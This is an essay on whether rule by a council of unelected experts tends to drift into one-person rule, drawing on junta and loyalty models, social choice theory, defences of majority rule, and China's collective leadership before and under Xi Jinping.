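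Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that distrust can keep elites from uniting against a leader. Members of different factions may not learn that they all want the leader gone, because saying so outside their own circle is dangerous. Even if they find out, they have to agree on who rules afterwards. The weaker faction has no guarantee that the stronger one will share power, so it may be safer with the current leader. Kaire used data on 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017 to build a measure of how well elites can act together. In this measure, unity adds to the elites' strength only in proportion to the power they already hold. Elites with no power can't stop the leader even if they are united, and powerful elites may fail to do so if they are divided.

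The two explanations suggest different precautions for the nine specialists, though neither does much good once the chair controls the police. If free riding is the problem, the council should make a few named people responsible for challenging the chair, so that nobody can leave it to someone else. If distrust is the problem, it needs a settled rule for choosing the next chair, which would make removing the current one less frightening.

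### Why a frightened ruler prefers loyal people

Once the chair has more power than his colleagues, he has to decide which advisers to keep. Able ones would help him govern well, but they could also help someone else replace him.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses this choice. In the paper, a ruler doesn't know whether she is in danger, so she hires an adviser to tell her. If she is in danger, she can save herself with a safe policy that requires sacrifices, but she loses power if she chooses the risky one. The adviser may secretly favour the opposition, and he can betray her by telling her she is safe when she isn't.

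A good adviser is more dangerous to a ruler because he knows when a lie would work. Suppose the ruler is in danger 30 per cent of the time. An adviser who is never wrong can wait until she really is in danger, reassure her, and be certain that she will fall. When an adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time sees signs of danger, the chance that the danger is real is only 39 per cent. If he lies and she survives, she will find out and stop paying him, so he is more likely to tell her what he thinks. But even when he is honest, he misses four out of ten real dangers.

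Repression worsens the trade-off between loyalty and good advice over time. A ruler who has jailed or killed opponents can expect harsher treatment if she loses power, so she cares more about loyalty and less about advice, and then makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin mention that Vladimir Putin had given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

Subordinates' job prospects without the ruler also affect their loyalty. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), Zakharov treats loyalty as a subordinate's choice. A respected economist might keep her job under the next government or find one at a foreign university. A bodyguard whom the ruler made a minister probably couldn't do either, so he has more reason to keep the ruler in power.

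These models are simple. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of an earlier paper on dictators and their advisers called its model a "toy model" that illustrates how things work but isn't much use for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin do cite five empirical studies that found a trade-off between loyalty and competence in various settings. They also acknowledge exceptions, such as the technocrats Franco brought into Spain's government in the late 1950s, though they point out that repression had already fallen sharply by then. In another theory they cite, the ruler appoints the best general available and keeps him short of money.

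An insecure ruler might also keep a competent central bank while filling the security services with friends, since economists command no soldiers and pose little threat to him. That would preserve some of the benefits of expertise for a while, but the experts would now be working for him.

This may be the most damaging part of the drift argument for advocates of government by experts. They wanted the nine to rule because the nine knew more than anyone else. If the chair becomes insecure and replaces them with people who depend on him, the country has given up elections and also lost the expertise that was supposed to make up for it.

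### Tullock's shrinking junta

The economist Gordon Tullock made the general claim in his book *Autocracy* (1987), writing that a junta "characteristically shrinks to one man". He imagined that one member would try to gain power over the rest. If he succeeded, he would rule alone. If he failed, the others would get rid of him, and then somebody else would try. Tullock expected this to continue until one person was left.

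Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, showed that a junta need not end in one-person rule. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, which could represent the number of troops he commands. Any group with more than half of the junta's total power can expel the rest, and expelled members get no further say. Members divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, so each would prefer a smaller junta, provided he can stay in it.

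Among three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, no one can rule alone, because any two outweigh the third. But any two can also expel the third, which would immediately give each of the two a bigger share. The table shows what happens next.

| Who joins forces | Weaker partner's share | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 expel 5 | Member 3 goes from 25% to 43% | Member 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 expel 4 | Member 3 goes from 25% to 38% | Member 5 expels 3 |
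| 4 and 5 expel 3 | Member 4 goes from 33% to 44% | Member 5 expels 4 |

If member 3 helps member 4 expel member 5, he will be left alone with someone stronger than he is, so he refuses. For the same reason, he won't help member 5 expel member 4, and member 4 won't help member 5 expel member 3. The three-man junta therefore lasts indefinitely. Tullock noticed that nothing stops members of a junta from expelling each other, but he missed that this also makes them afraid to begin expelling anyone.

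The result depends on how patient the members are. If we ignore the small cost the model attaches to each change of government, member 3 can have 43 per cent of the benefits for one period or 25 per cent for ever. He prefers the single period only if he values each period at less than about 42 per cent of the one before. If all the members are this short-sighted, Tullock is right. Members 3 and 4 expel 5, and then member 4, who started out in the middle, expels 3 and rules alone.

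A larger group can expel members without ending up with a single ruler. Suppose a fourth member with a power of 7.5 joins the three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. They expel him, because their combined power is 12 and they form a stable group without him. They would expel him even if he raised his power to 11.5. He would do better to cut it to between 4 and 5, because he could then form a stable group with the members whose powers are 3 and 4, and the three would expel the member with 5. So being weaker can help a member in this model, although the economists point out that gaining power helps in some other situations.

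The same rule determines which group sizes are stable when all members have nearly equal power. A pair is unstable because the slightly stronger member expels the other. A group of three is stable because any majority would be a pair, which would then break down. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because three members can expel the rest and form a stable group. The next stable sizes are 7, 15, 31 and 63. A council of 100 nearly equal members, about the size of Scott's Continental Control, would expel 37 and stop at 63.

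### What happens if power can grow

The model answers Tullock well, but in it each member's power stays the same while the members decide whom to expel. In the drift argument, the chair's power grows as he appoints friends, learns things his colleagues don't know and gets to know the generals.

Suppose the member with power 5 slowly increases it to 8. The other two still have only 7 between them, so he expels them both and rules alone. The junta was stable only as long as no member had more power than the other two combined.

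The trouble may start even earlier. If member 3 realises that member 5 will grow to 8, staying in the group no longer protects him, because he will soon be expelled anyway. He may as well help member 4 expel member 5 now and get 43 per cent for one period. Member 4 then expels him and rules alone. This goes beyond the economists' examples but follows from the same payoffs. Members lose their reason for restraint if they expect one of them to keep growing and can stop him only by expelling him.

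The example of the member with 7.5 partly supports the other side. If an ambitious member's power grows visibly, but not fast enough to outweigh everyone else, his colleagues may unite against him. A would-be ruler therefore does best to gain power secretly or very quickly. Much depends on how much his colleagues can see, and regular meetings and shared accounts would help them see much more.

The economists' theorem doesn't refute the drift argument, but it shows that a lack of elections alone isn't enough to produce a strongman. A group without elections can last if its members look ahead and nobody can gain much power. Drift needs something more, such as a chair who controls appointments, or colleagues too frightened or short-sighted to act. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, notes that some recent work on autocratic elites gives more weight to chance, routine and non-rational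 decisions. These could help or hinder a takeover. Member 3 might fail to think ahead and join a plot that ruins him, or the chair might never think of taking over.

### Letting the losers keep their votes

Acemoglu and colleagues also analyzed a democratic version of the model, based on coalitions in a legislature. The members' powers of 3, 4 and 5 now represent votes, and members left out of the government keep theirs. A government needs more than half of the total vote, which includes the votes of members outside it.

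Members 3 and 4 can now form a government with 7 of the 12 votes. Member 4 cannot then push member 3 out, because member 5, whom they excluded from government, can still vote. Members 3 and 5 would outvote member 4 by 8 to 4. In the model, member 5 opposes the change because every reorganisation leaves everybody slightly worse off. In a real legislature he would probably have a better reason, such as the hope of replacing member 4 as member 3's partner.

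Oddly, this makes the democratic government smaller, with two members instead of three. The economists warn against reading too much into this, because in many undemocratic countries far fewer people have a chance of joining the government. Losing power is also much less serious in the democracy, because Member 5 can come back into office, while an expelled junta member has no vote with which to return.

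The model covers votes among politicians, not millions of citizens, but it suggests why elections make power easier to share. Elections give politicians outside the government some power that those inside it can't take away. This works only if the government must keep counting the losers' votes. If member 4 could stop member 5 from voting, member 3 would be in the same danger as in the junta.

### Does it matter that the rulers are experts?

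Most of the argument would apply equally to nine generals, priests or party officials. Any committee that governs a country needs someone to settle disputes, and any group that answers to nobody has trouble enforcing its own rules. Free riding and distrust don't depend on whether the members are experts.

Expert councils are particularly vulnerable because their members usually don't command any troops. In a military junta, several generals may have their own soldiers, so the others can fight back if one of them tries to take over. On an expert council, in the terms of the model, nine experts might have a power of 1 each while the head of the security forces has 10, so he can remove them all whenever he likes. The experts need him to enforce their decisions, as unelected rulers generally will unless AI can do the work of the police. Specialists also tend to know only one field well, so they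 rely heavily on whoever coordinates them. The best of them can take a job abroad rather than stay and resist.

The experts' professional standards may give them some protection against the chair. If only qualified engineers can run the grid, everyone notices when he gives the job to someone unqualified. Promoting people through examinations would protect them more, because the chair would no longer control many of the appointments. In a junta, by contrast, the leader can promote anyone he likes, so a defender of government by experts could reasonably propose a council based on examinations. But the chair could still pick the most loyal of the qualified candidates, and he would have an obvious interest in choosing the examiners.

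## The case that elections settle disagreement

Even if a council of nine specialists governed for decades without coming under the control of its chair, people could still object to it. The council might close the ports during an epidemic, with the result that dockers lose three months' wages and fewer old people die inland. A docker could accept that the council predicted both effects correctly and still ask why nine people he didn't choose get to decide how much his wages matter.

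The disagreement argument starts from his question. It has four steps:

1. People differ in their interests and values as well as in what they know.
2. No expertise shows whose interests or values should win.
3. People who share a country still need one binding decision on many matters.
4. If a procedure gives everyone an equal say and lets the losers try again, people can accept it without agreeing on the result.

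In *Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski traces conflict to scarce goods such as land and university places, actions that affect other people, views about how others should behave, and ambition. Small matters can also cause conflict. *How Democracy Works* mentions French disputes over whether people may go naked on public beaches and, more recently, whether women may cover themselves there from head to toe.

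The argument depends mainly on the claim about expertise. Doctors and economists can estimate the lives saved and wages lost by closing a port, but, as with the capital gains tax, they can't determine from their training how to weigh one against the other. Moral questions may still have right answers. The argument requires only that nobody can demonstrate those answers to the people who lose out.

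Some disagreements need no common decision, since people of different religions can go to different churches. But a port is either open or closed.

### Adding up the gains

Suppose a country can afford either irrigation for its farmers or trams for its city, and somebody has measured what each group would gain. An economist might suggest choosing the policy with the larger total gain.

| Policy | Farmers' gain | City's gain | Total | Total if the city's scale doubles |
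| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: irrigation | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B: trams | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Suppose farmers gain 6 units from irrigation and 3 from trams, while city people gain 2 from irrigation and 4 from trams. Irrigation wins by 8 to 7. If we double the numbers on the city's scale, trams win by 11 to 10, although nobody's situation has changed and city people still gain twice as much from trams as from irrigation. Adding the two groups' scores is a bit like adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit. Somebody first has to decide how much of a farmer's gain equals one unit of a city dweller's, and they would still have to decide this even if an AI system could predict everyone's preferences exactly.

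The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow believed comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen thought this discarded too much information, and proposed using comparable measures of welfare or of what people are able to do with their lives. Sen seems right about easy cases, since one person's broken leg is plainly worse than another's missed bus. But the disagreement argument can still hold if he is right, because it only requires that reasonable people judge such comparisons differently.

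The judgement matters more in some cases than in others. In the table, irrigation is the better choice as long as a unit of the city's gain counts for less than one and a half times a unit of the farmers'. If everyone's idea of a fair rate is below that, they can disagree about the rate and still choose irrigation. If both groups gain more from the same policy, the rate makes no difference, which is why people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree to prevent a famine.

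### Majorities that go in a circle

Counting votes avoids adding up gains, but it creates a different problem. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose one building project.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | School | Hospital | Road |
| Pensioners | Hospital | Road | School |
| Commuters | Road | School | Hospital |

Suppose a country can build only one of three things: a school, a hospital or a road. Parents and commuters prefer the school to the hospital, parents and pensioners prefer the hospital to the road, and pensioners and commuters prefer the road to the school. Whichever one the country builds, two of the three groups would rather have another.

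The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle. Most voters may prefer a school to a hospital, the hospital to a road, and the road to the school. Whoever sets the order of voting can then decide the result, because the option held back until the last vote wins. If the first vote is between the school and the hospital, the school wins and then loses to the road. If the first vote is between the hospital and the road, the hospital wins and then loses to the school.

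Arrow asked, while still a graduate student, whether some cleverer method could avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking. In plain words, they are:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
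- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- There is no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions.

This rules out a general recipe that uses only rankings, but not every vote goes in a circle. Three voters can rank three options, without ties, in 216 combinations, and only 12 of those produce a circle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters will always produce a consistent majority ranking if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from his favourite. The favourite of the voter in the middle comes first.

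*How Democracy Works* describes a French dispute in which one large group opposed same-sex marriage, another large group supported it, and a smaller group wanted to allow it without the right to adopt. If both large groups preferred that compromise to total defeat, it would have beaten either alternative in a head-to-head vote, even though it was the first choice of only the smaller group.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask voters to grade each option, such as "good" or "terrible", and rank the options by their middle grade. This method meets suitably reworded versions of all five conditions, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover it. But it works only if "good" means roughly the same to different voters, which brings back some of the difficulty of comparing one person's judgments with another's.

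The condition about pairs is the most disputed. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that under it, the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in 2000 would have had to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. But dropping the condition can let voters gain by being dishonest. If they award points by rank, for example, they can help their favourite by dishonestly putting its main rival last. When someone raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda, who had proposed such a system, he reportedly answered that his system was meant for honest people.

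William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in 1982 that Arrow's result makes the idea of democracy as government by the will of the people meaningless. If the road wins only because of the order of voting, it is hard to say that the people willed a road. This is a serious problem for a populist leader who claims to speak for the people. It does less harm to the disagreement argument, which doesn't depend on a popular will. A parent can accept the road because the vote was fair and there will be another vote. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove officials.

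However, parents could reasonably complain that the chair, by setting the agenda, had more influence over the result than they did, even though their votes counted equally. Rules about who sets the agenda reduce this advantage but don't remove it. The same theorem would apply to experts who tried to rank policies from citizens' rankings. They could avoid it by comparing how much different people gain, but that requires the judgement hidden in the irrigation example.

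### Kelsen on compromise

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist who helped write his country's 1920 constitution, defended parliaments when both fascists and communists claimed to know the common good. He thought no society starts out with harmonious interests and people have to create harmony through constant compromise. In a parliament, the majority knows it may need the minority's votes later, or become the minority itself. A party that wants to close the ports for a year might therefore settle for six months and some compensation for dockworkers.

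Lagerspetz's *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision* separates two arguments Kelsen gave for majority rule. One relies on relativism, the view that nobody can know absolute values, so nobody may impose them. Lagerspetz criticises this argument, and it does seem insufficient, because if we can't know any value to be correct, we can't know that people ought to count equally either.

Kelsen also argued that majority rule maximises liberty, which he defined as agreement between a person's will and the rules he lives under. In a country of 100 people, if 51 votes can change a law, at most 50 people have to live under a law they want to change. If a change takes 67 votes, as many as 66 may have to. The argument supports simple majorities over larger ones, but it counts a weak preference the same as a strong one.

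Compromise also works better for some disputes than for others. Two parties can split a sum of money, but someone who thinks abortion is murder is unlikely to be satisfied by a shorter time limit. A majority that is sure of winning every election has little reason to bargain. Kelsen did not rely on bargaining alone. In the *Introduction* to a volume on his thought, Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) stress his work on protecting minorities and on judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws.

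### Elections in place of fighting

Kelsen hoped that parties would compromise. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, asks for much less. He defends democracy as a system in which competitive elections choose the rulers, and argues that such elections alone can keep people from killing each other.

To show how little is necessary, he imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes a share *x* of whatever the government has to give, the loser gets the rest, and they toss again at the end of the term. The loser will accept defeat if

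(1 − *x*) + the value of future tosses > the value of fighting.

In an invented example, the winner of each coin toss takes 70 per cent and the loser 30 per cent, and both parties value each term at 90 per cent of the one before. If the coin is fair, a party that has just lost expects 0.3 now and an average of 0.5 in every later term, worth 4.8 in total. If fighting would be worth only 4, after allowing for the damage, the party waits. But if it expects to win just one toss in ten, waiting is worth about 3.4, so it fights. It needs roughly a 28 per cent chance of winning each toss for waiting to be worthwhile.

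The two parties could instead sign a permanent deal that divides everything according to their strength. Przeworski thinks it would break down because no contract can cover every situation, and whoever decides the remaining cases could escape the deal much as the chair escapes the other eight specialists. His solution is to let the power to decide those cases change hands.

Votes have an advantage over coin tosses because they show how many people would resist a government, and over what. A dictator needs secret police to learn this. Przeworski borrows Friedrich Engels's phrase for ballots, "paper stones". But the number of votes is a poor guide to who would win a fight once a small professional army can defeat a large crowd. Przeworski regards it as something of a miracle that people with guns obey people without them.

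Elections settle disagreement only under certain conditions. In the data Adam Przeworski had in 1999, democracy lasted about eight years on average in the poorest countries, and it was more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats. *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* quotes the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, who argue that real competition also depends on political rights, neutral electoral machinery and predictable law.

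Przeworski gives the docker a reason to wait for the next election, but no reason to think that the government has a right to close the port. Przeworski says he isn't persuaded that voting creates a duty to obey.

### Equal respect

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, tries to supply that missing reason. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who has lost an argument over rights. She asks why these 500 legislators should decide, and why the views of those who agreed with her didn't get more weight. The legislators can answer that she had an equal say in electing them, and that majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as possible while counting all opinions equally.

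The nine specialists would struggle with both questions, because they could only reply that they know more, which doesn't answer her if she disputes their values. Waldron notes that even the US Supreme Court decides by five votes to four, although its judges represent nobody and have no claim of their own to equal treatment.

A coin toss also treats people equally, but it ignores what they think. If 90 people want a school and 10 want a road, the coin gives the road an even chance. Waldron cites the mathematician Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only method that meets certain basic conditions of fairness and responsiveness. The theorem applies only to a choice between two options, so it doesn't resolve the circle among the parents, pensioners and commuters.

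Majority rule isn't a fair way to decide everything. Waldron agrees that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard, though he thinks they could vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws.

Waldron also rejects the comparison with Ulysses, which Blinder used to defend the Fed's independence. Tying yourself to the mast makes sense if you fear a lapse of will, but not if you may honestly change your mind. On this view, a legislature could reasonably protect interest rates from politicians who want a boom before an election. It would have a much weaker reason to protect one party's idea of a fair tax code from the next party in power.

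Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, objects that disagreement alone doesn't oblige a government to be neutral. He seems to be right. Disagreement about slavery was no reason to compromise or to give slaveholders' opinions special care. Disagreement supports majority rule only if we also believe that everyone deserves an equal say, which a believer in rule by the wise would reject.

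The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, bases his argument for democracy on the idea that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, and they tend to misjudge other people's interests in ways that favour their own. A ruler who sincerely tries to treat everyone equally will therefore make mistakes that suit people like himself, and those who lose out can't tell his honest errors from contempt. Christiano believes that people have a basic interest in *seeing* that their society treats them as equals, and that an equal vote is a form of equal treatment they can all see, even when they disagree about everything else.

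He admits that this works best where people have roughly equal stakes in the outcome. Citizens of one country usually do over the long run, because they share its courts, schools and taxes. It is harder to justify giving villagers and residents of a distant city an equal vote each on a motorway through the village.

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), another excerpt from *Against Democracy*, Brennan attacks Christiano's related claim that someone who disobeys a democratic law treats himself "like a god or the others like children". This claim is weak, because a nurse can believe that she knows more about vaccines than her neighbours do without believing that she matters more. But the point about bias still holds, because she may overestimate how well her knowledge lets her judge what her neighbours need.

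People can disagree about voting rules too. If they vote on which rule to use, they need another rule for that vote, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* raises this objection to arguments such as Waldron's. He can reply that every system has to start with some procedure that no earlier procedure chose, including government by experts, where somebody must choose the experts. That is true, but it means no country can use fair procedures to choose all of its procedures.

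### Dahl on guardians

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by guardians, meaning experts who govern because of their superior knowledge and virtue. He argued that guardians would have to know what government should aim at, want it more than their own advantage, and know how to bring it about. A specialist's training covers at most part of the last requirement. A physicist may know what a nuclear warhead would do to a city but have no special insight into how many foreign civilians a country can justifiably threaten to deter an attack.

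Defenders of guardianship, or rule by experts, point out that sensible people obey their doctors. Dahl answered that a patient who takes a surgeon's advice can still refuse the operation or find another surgeon. Guardians would have the final say over public decisions, and citizens could not refuse those decisions or choose other guardians.

Dahl's comparison with surgery isn't perfect, since a single voter can't refuse the government's decisions either and has to persuade millions of others to change the government. Dahl also has to explain why ordinary people should choose the aims if nobody is an expert on them. He presumed that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests, which is plausible when a farmer votes on his own irrigation but less so when he votes on somebody else's hospital.

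In 1959 Dahl described competitive politics as, roughly speaking, "bribery of the electorate by politicians". Farmers backed whoever promised high crop prices, and businessmen backed whoever promised low taxes. Even on this account, voters bring their interests into politics, while a council of specialists might overlook them.

### Is a fair procedure enough?

Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, is an instrumentalist, which means he judges a procedure only by its results, using impartial moral standards. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) points out that the standard needn't be welfare. He imagines a leader with no rivals who uses his power to keep everyone else on equal terms. If elections would produce a more unequal society, even someone who values equality above everything might have to prefer the leader.

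One of his arguments is that political power forces people to do things, and that only protecting their interests or rights can justify this. If experts would protect the docker better than voters would, it seems strange to sacrifice his health to preserve his vote.

Waldron or Christiano could reply that the docker disagrees with the experts about what protecting him means. Someone has to choose the impartial standards, and people disagree about those as much as they do about ports. This is a good answer to experts who claim a right to rule but a weaker one to Arneson, because some results can be better even when people disagree about them. Few people would keep a perfectly fair procedure if it produced a famine every year. Waldron himself says clear evidence that one institution identified people's rights better would weigh very heavily in its favour.

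*What is democracy for?*, an essay from the blog The Hazy Path, puts the instrumentalist view more bluntly, calling democracy a tool to "cast aside when unsuitable". Its example is an emergency hospital after a disaster, where patients would die while staff worked out the fairest order of treatment. But the patients all want the same thing, so this is an easy case for skipping the vote. One commenter replies that since nobody can pick an impartial arbiter, giving everybody a say is the next best thing.

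David Estlund, whose question "who made you boss?" Brennan tried to answer, takes a position in between. He argues that if equal treatment were all that mattered, a country might as well choose its laws by lottery. His view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, is that democracy has authority because it makes better decisions than chance would, and better ones than any other system that all reasonable citizens could accept. Experts might do better still, but reasonable people can always object to any particular choice of experts. Estlund therefore does not have to claim that voters are wise. The weakness of this view is that someone has to decide whose objections count as reasonable.

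Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, makes the bolder argument that the many can be expected to decide better than the experts. She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a random group of moderately able problem-solvers usually outperforms a group of the best. The best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while somebody in a mixed group can usually see a way forward. Several critics dispute both the theorem and its use in politics. The theorem also assumes that the problem-solvers would recognise a better solution if they saw one and that they all want the same thing, but parents, pensioners and commuters could pool their ideas and still want different buildings.

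Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority rule when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 10,000 people vote independently on a question with one right answer, and each has a 51 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 49 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Real voters read the same newspapers and persuade each other, so they are far from independent.

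Even if the theorem applied, it would be hard to reconcile with the disagreement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on democracy notes that a losing minority would then have strong grounds to think it was mistaken. It would have no good reason to keep opposing the government and try to win the next election. People who think elections find the truth and people who think they settle disagreements can support the same parliament, but they have to view its opposition very differently.

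### Minorities that always lose

The promise that losers can try again means little to people who will lose every time. Arneson gives the example of Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could pass laws that subordinated Catholics even though every Catholic could vote. Northern Ireland was in fact somewhat less democratic than that, since some towns drew their council wards to favour Protestants and many adults could not vote in local elections until 1969. But fairer wards would not have given Catholics a majority in Northern Ireland's parliament.

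Waldron answers by distinguishing people who lose a vote from people whose rights are at stake in it. A man who votes against abortion and loses hasn't suffered tyranny merely because others disagreed with him. Waldron worries about cases in which the two groups are the same, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators lose. He thinks this is rare in societies that take rights seriously, but he accepts that his argument fails in societies that don't, which is where minorities most need protection.

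Christiano argues that democratic authority has a built-in limit. A legislature has authority because it treats people publicly as equals, so it loses that authority when it clearly violates their basic rights. Even a law that bars just one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two has no democratic authority, he argues, however large the majority in favour.

Someone has to enforce rights, and the obvious candidate is a court of unelected experts. Christiano accepts this if the court reliably strikes down the laws it should and leaves the others alone, though he isn't sure that American courts do. He therefore concedes something to technocracy. Enforcing rights also doesn't help every minority. An indigenous people may keep all its rights and still lose every vote on land and language to a well-meaning majority. Christiano thinks a country should then change its institutions so that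 the same group doesn't keep losing.

Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement, reached after three decades of violence, created an assembly in which major decisions need support from both Catholics and Protestants. This departs from simple majority rule by giving each community a veto. Disputes between the parties have stopped the assembly from working for years at a time.

Przeworski argues that a permanent minority is dangerous as well as unfair, because people with no chance of winning have no reason to wait for the next election. Unelected government would not obviously help them. A council of specialists might treat them better than the majority would, as American judges did when they ordered schools to desegregate, but if it doesn't, neither the minority nor anyone else can vote it out.

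### When the dispute is about facts

Researchers can find out whether a vaccine works by giving it to thousands of people, giving thousands of others a placebo, and counting who falls ill. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so voting on it would make no sense.

Christiano has suggested a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Voters would decide whether to make the vaccine compulsory and who should get it first, and scientists would determine whether it prevents disease. Citizens wouldn't need to understand immunology, since they could rely on parties, unions and newspapers to tell them whether the government was pursuing their aims.

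This is sensible, but aims and means are hard to separate. A regulator must decide how much evidence to require before approving the vaccine. Some people may suffer side effects that a longer trial would have revealed, but others will die waiting if the trial is extended. Statisticians can estimate how many people each choice would harm, but they can't say which mistake is worse.

The line between facts and values is also hard to draw because many disagreements that seem to be about values are partly about facts. Two people who argue over the minimum wage may both want poor families to have more money and disagree only about how many jobs it would destroy. Good evidence could end their argument, while a vote would only show which view had more support. But if one of them cares more about the workers who get a pay rise and the other about those who lose their jobs, no study will settle it.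 Many real arguments involve both kinds of disagreement, and the people having them often don't know how much of their dispute is about facts and how much is about values.

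## What the historical cases show

A historical case supports the drift argument only if experts or a collective leadership were in charge first and one person ended up ruling them. Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, relied on a team of economists, but he took power before he gave them control of policy. Chile is therefore not evidence either way on whether government by experts drifts into one-person rule.

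### The rules China made after Mao

Events in China since 1976 happened in the order we would expect if government by experts led to strongman rule. Mao Zedong ruled until he died that year. His Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in the Cultural Revolution he turned on his own colleagues, including Deng Xiaoping, whom he purged twice. By the end of 1978 Deng was the country's most powerful leader. He put less blame on Mao than on a system that let one man collect so much power. In a 1980 speech he warned that such concentration of power was "liable to give rise to arbitrary rule by individuals".

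*China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018) describes how Deng and his colleagues limited the power of individual leaders. Officials got five-year terms, could serve at most two of them in the same post, and had to retire at a set age. The party handed much of economic policy to the cabinet. It also began to hold regular meetings of the Central Committee (a few hundred senior officials), the Politburo (about 25), and the Politburo's Standing Committee (seven or nine), which made the big decisions. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two terms.

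Other limits were only customs. From 2002, Politburo members aged 68 or older at a party congress had to retire. The next leader usually joined the Standing Committee at least five years before taking over. In *Burying Deng* (2025), Czin, a former CIA analyst, infers a "gentleman's agreement" that nobody would bring corruption charges against current or former members of the Standing Committee or of the commission that runs the army. He admits that his evidence, the absence of such charges, is circumstantial.

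Most of the people who rose under these rules were engineers. Jiang Zemin, who led the party from 1989 to 2002, had studied electrical engineering, and his successor Hu Jintao had studied hydraulic engineering. All nine members of the Standing Committee that took office with Hu in 2002 had trained as engineers. Each ran his own area of policy, and Hu was only first among equals, so on paper the committee resembled the imaginary council of nine specialists.

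Jiang handed over the party leadership in 2002 and Hu did the same in 2012, which Shirk calls a rare achievement in a communist system. Many scholars concluded that China had solved the problem of succession. Even Svolik, who had modelled how dictators escape their allies, wrote in 2012 that people would expect the next leader, Xi Jinping, to serve no more than two five-year terms. In *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, Fewsmith (2021) uses this failed prediction to ask where China experts went wrong.

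### How Xi removed the limits

Xi became the party's general secretary in November 2012, and less than a month later the party detained the first senior official in his campaign against corruption. The campaign soon reached Zhou Yongkang, the retired head of the security services, and two generals who had been vice-chairmen of the military commission. Czin thinks Xi targeted the army and the security services because they were the most powerful institutions, whether or not they were the most corrupt. One of the generals, Xu Caihou, had probably been involved in promoting every general for years, so all of them had reason to fear after his fall.

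*Dictator's Shadow* (Gueorguiev 2018) also counts 12 top posts that Xi held by 2018. Hu had held seven of them, but the other five were new. One was the chairmanship of a group for "comprehensively deepening reforms", which could take up almost anything from financial markets to pollution. Xi didn't have to take a colleague's job to get these powers, and no party rule stopped him from creating new posts.

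In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee held straw polls on who should join the leadership. The results were secret and only advisory, but many people believe that Xi became Hu's heir because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll. In 2017 Xi replaced the poll with interviews and conducted 57 of them himself. Only 78 of the 205 full members of the outgoing Central Committee kept their seats that year, whereas about half usually do.

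Xi named no heir in 2017, and in March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. He took a third term as party leader in 2022. Li Keqiang and another member left the Standing Committee, although both were young enough to stay. Zhang Youxia, a general whose father had served with Xi's father, kept his Politburo seat at 72.

Xi started with a public attack on some of the most dangerous people in the country, whereas the chair of the nine specialists relied on quiet appointments. Fewsmith argues that nobody could have charged Zhou Yongkang without long discussions among serving and retired leaders, probably including Jiang, which suggests that Xi's colleagues helped him get started.

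### Why the rules didn't hold

One of Shirk's six reasons, that collective leadership had been working badly, helps explain why Xi's colleagues went along with him. Under Hu, members of the Standing Committee avoided questioning each other for fear of an open split, so every bureaucracy had a patron at the top who pushed for a bigger budget. Corruption spread. Bo Xilai, who ran the city of Chongqing, campaigned openly for promotion, and his superiors did nothing until his police chief fled to an American consulate with information about a murder. By 2012 much of the elite and the public wanted a stronger leader.

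Personal rule can also arise without a scheming chair. A council may be so worried about one member dominating it that nobody can coordinate its work, and the resulting disorder makes people want a single leader. Anyone designing a council of experts would have to guard against this too.

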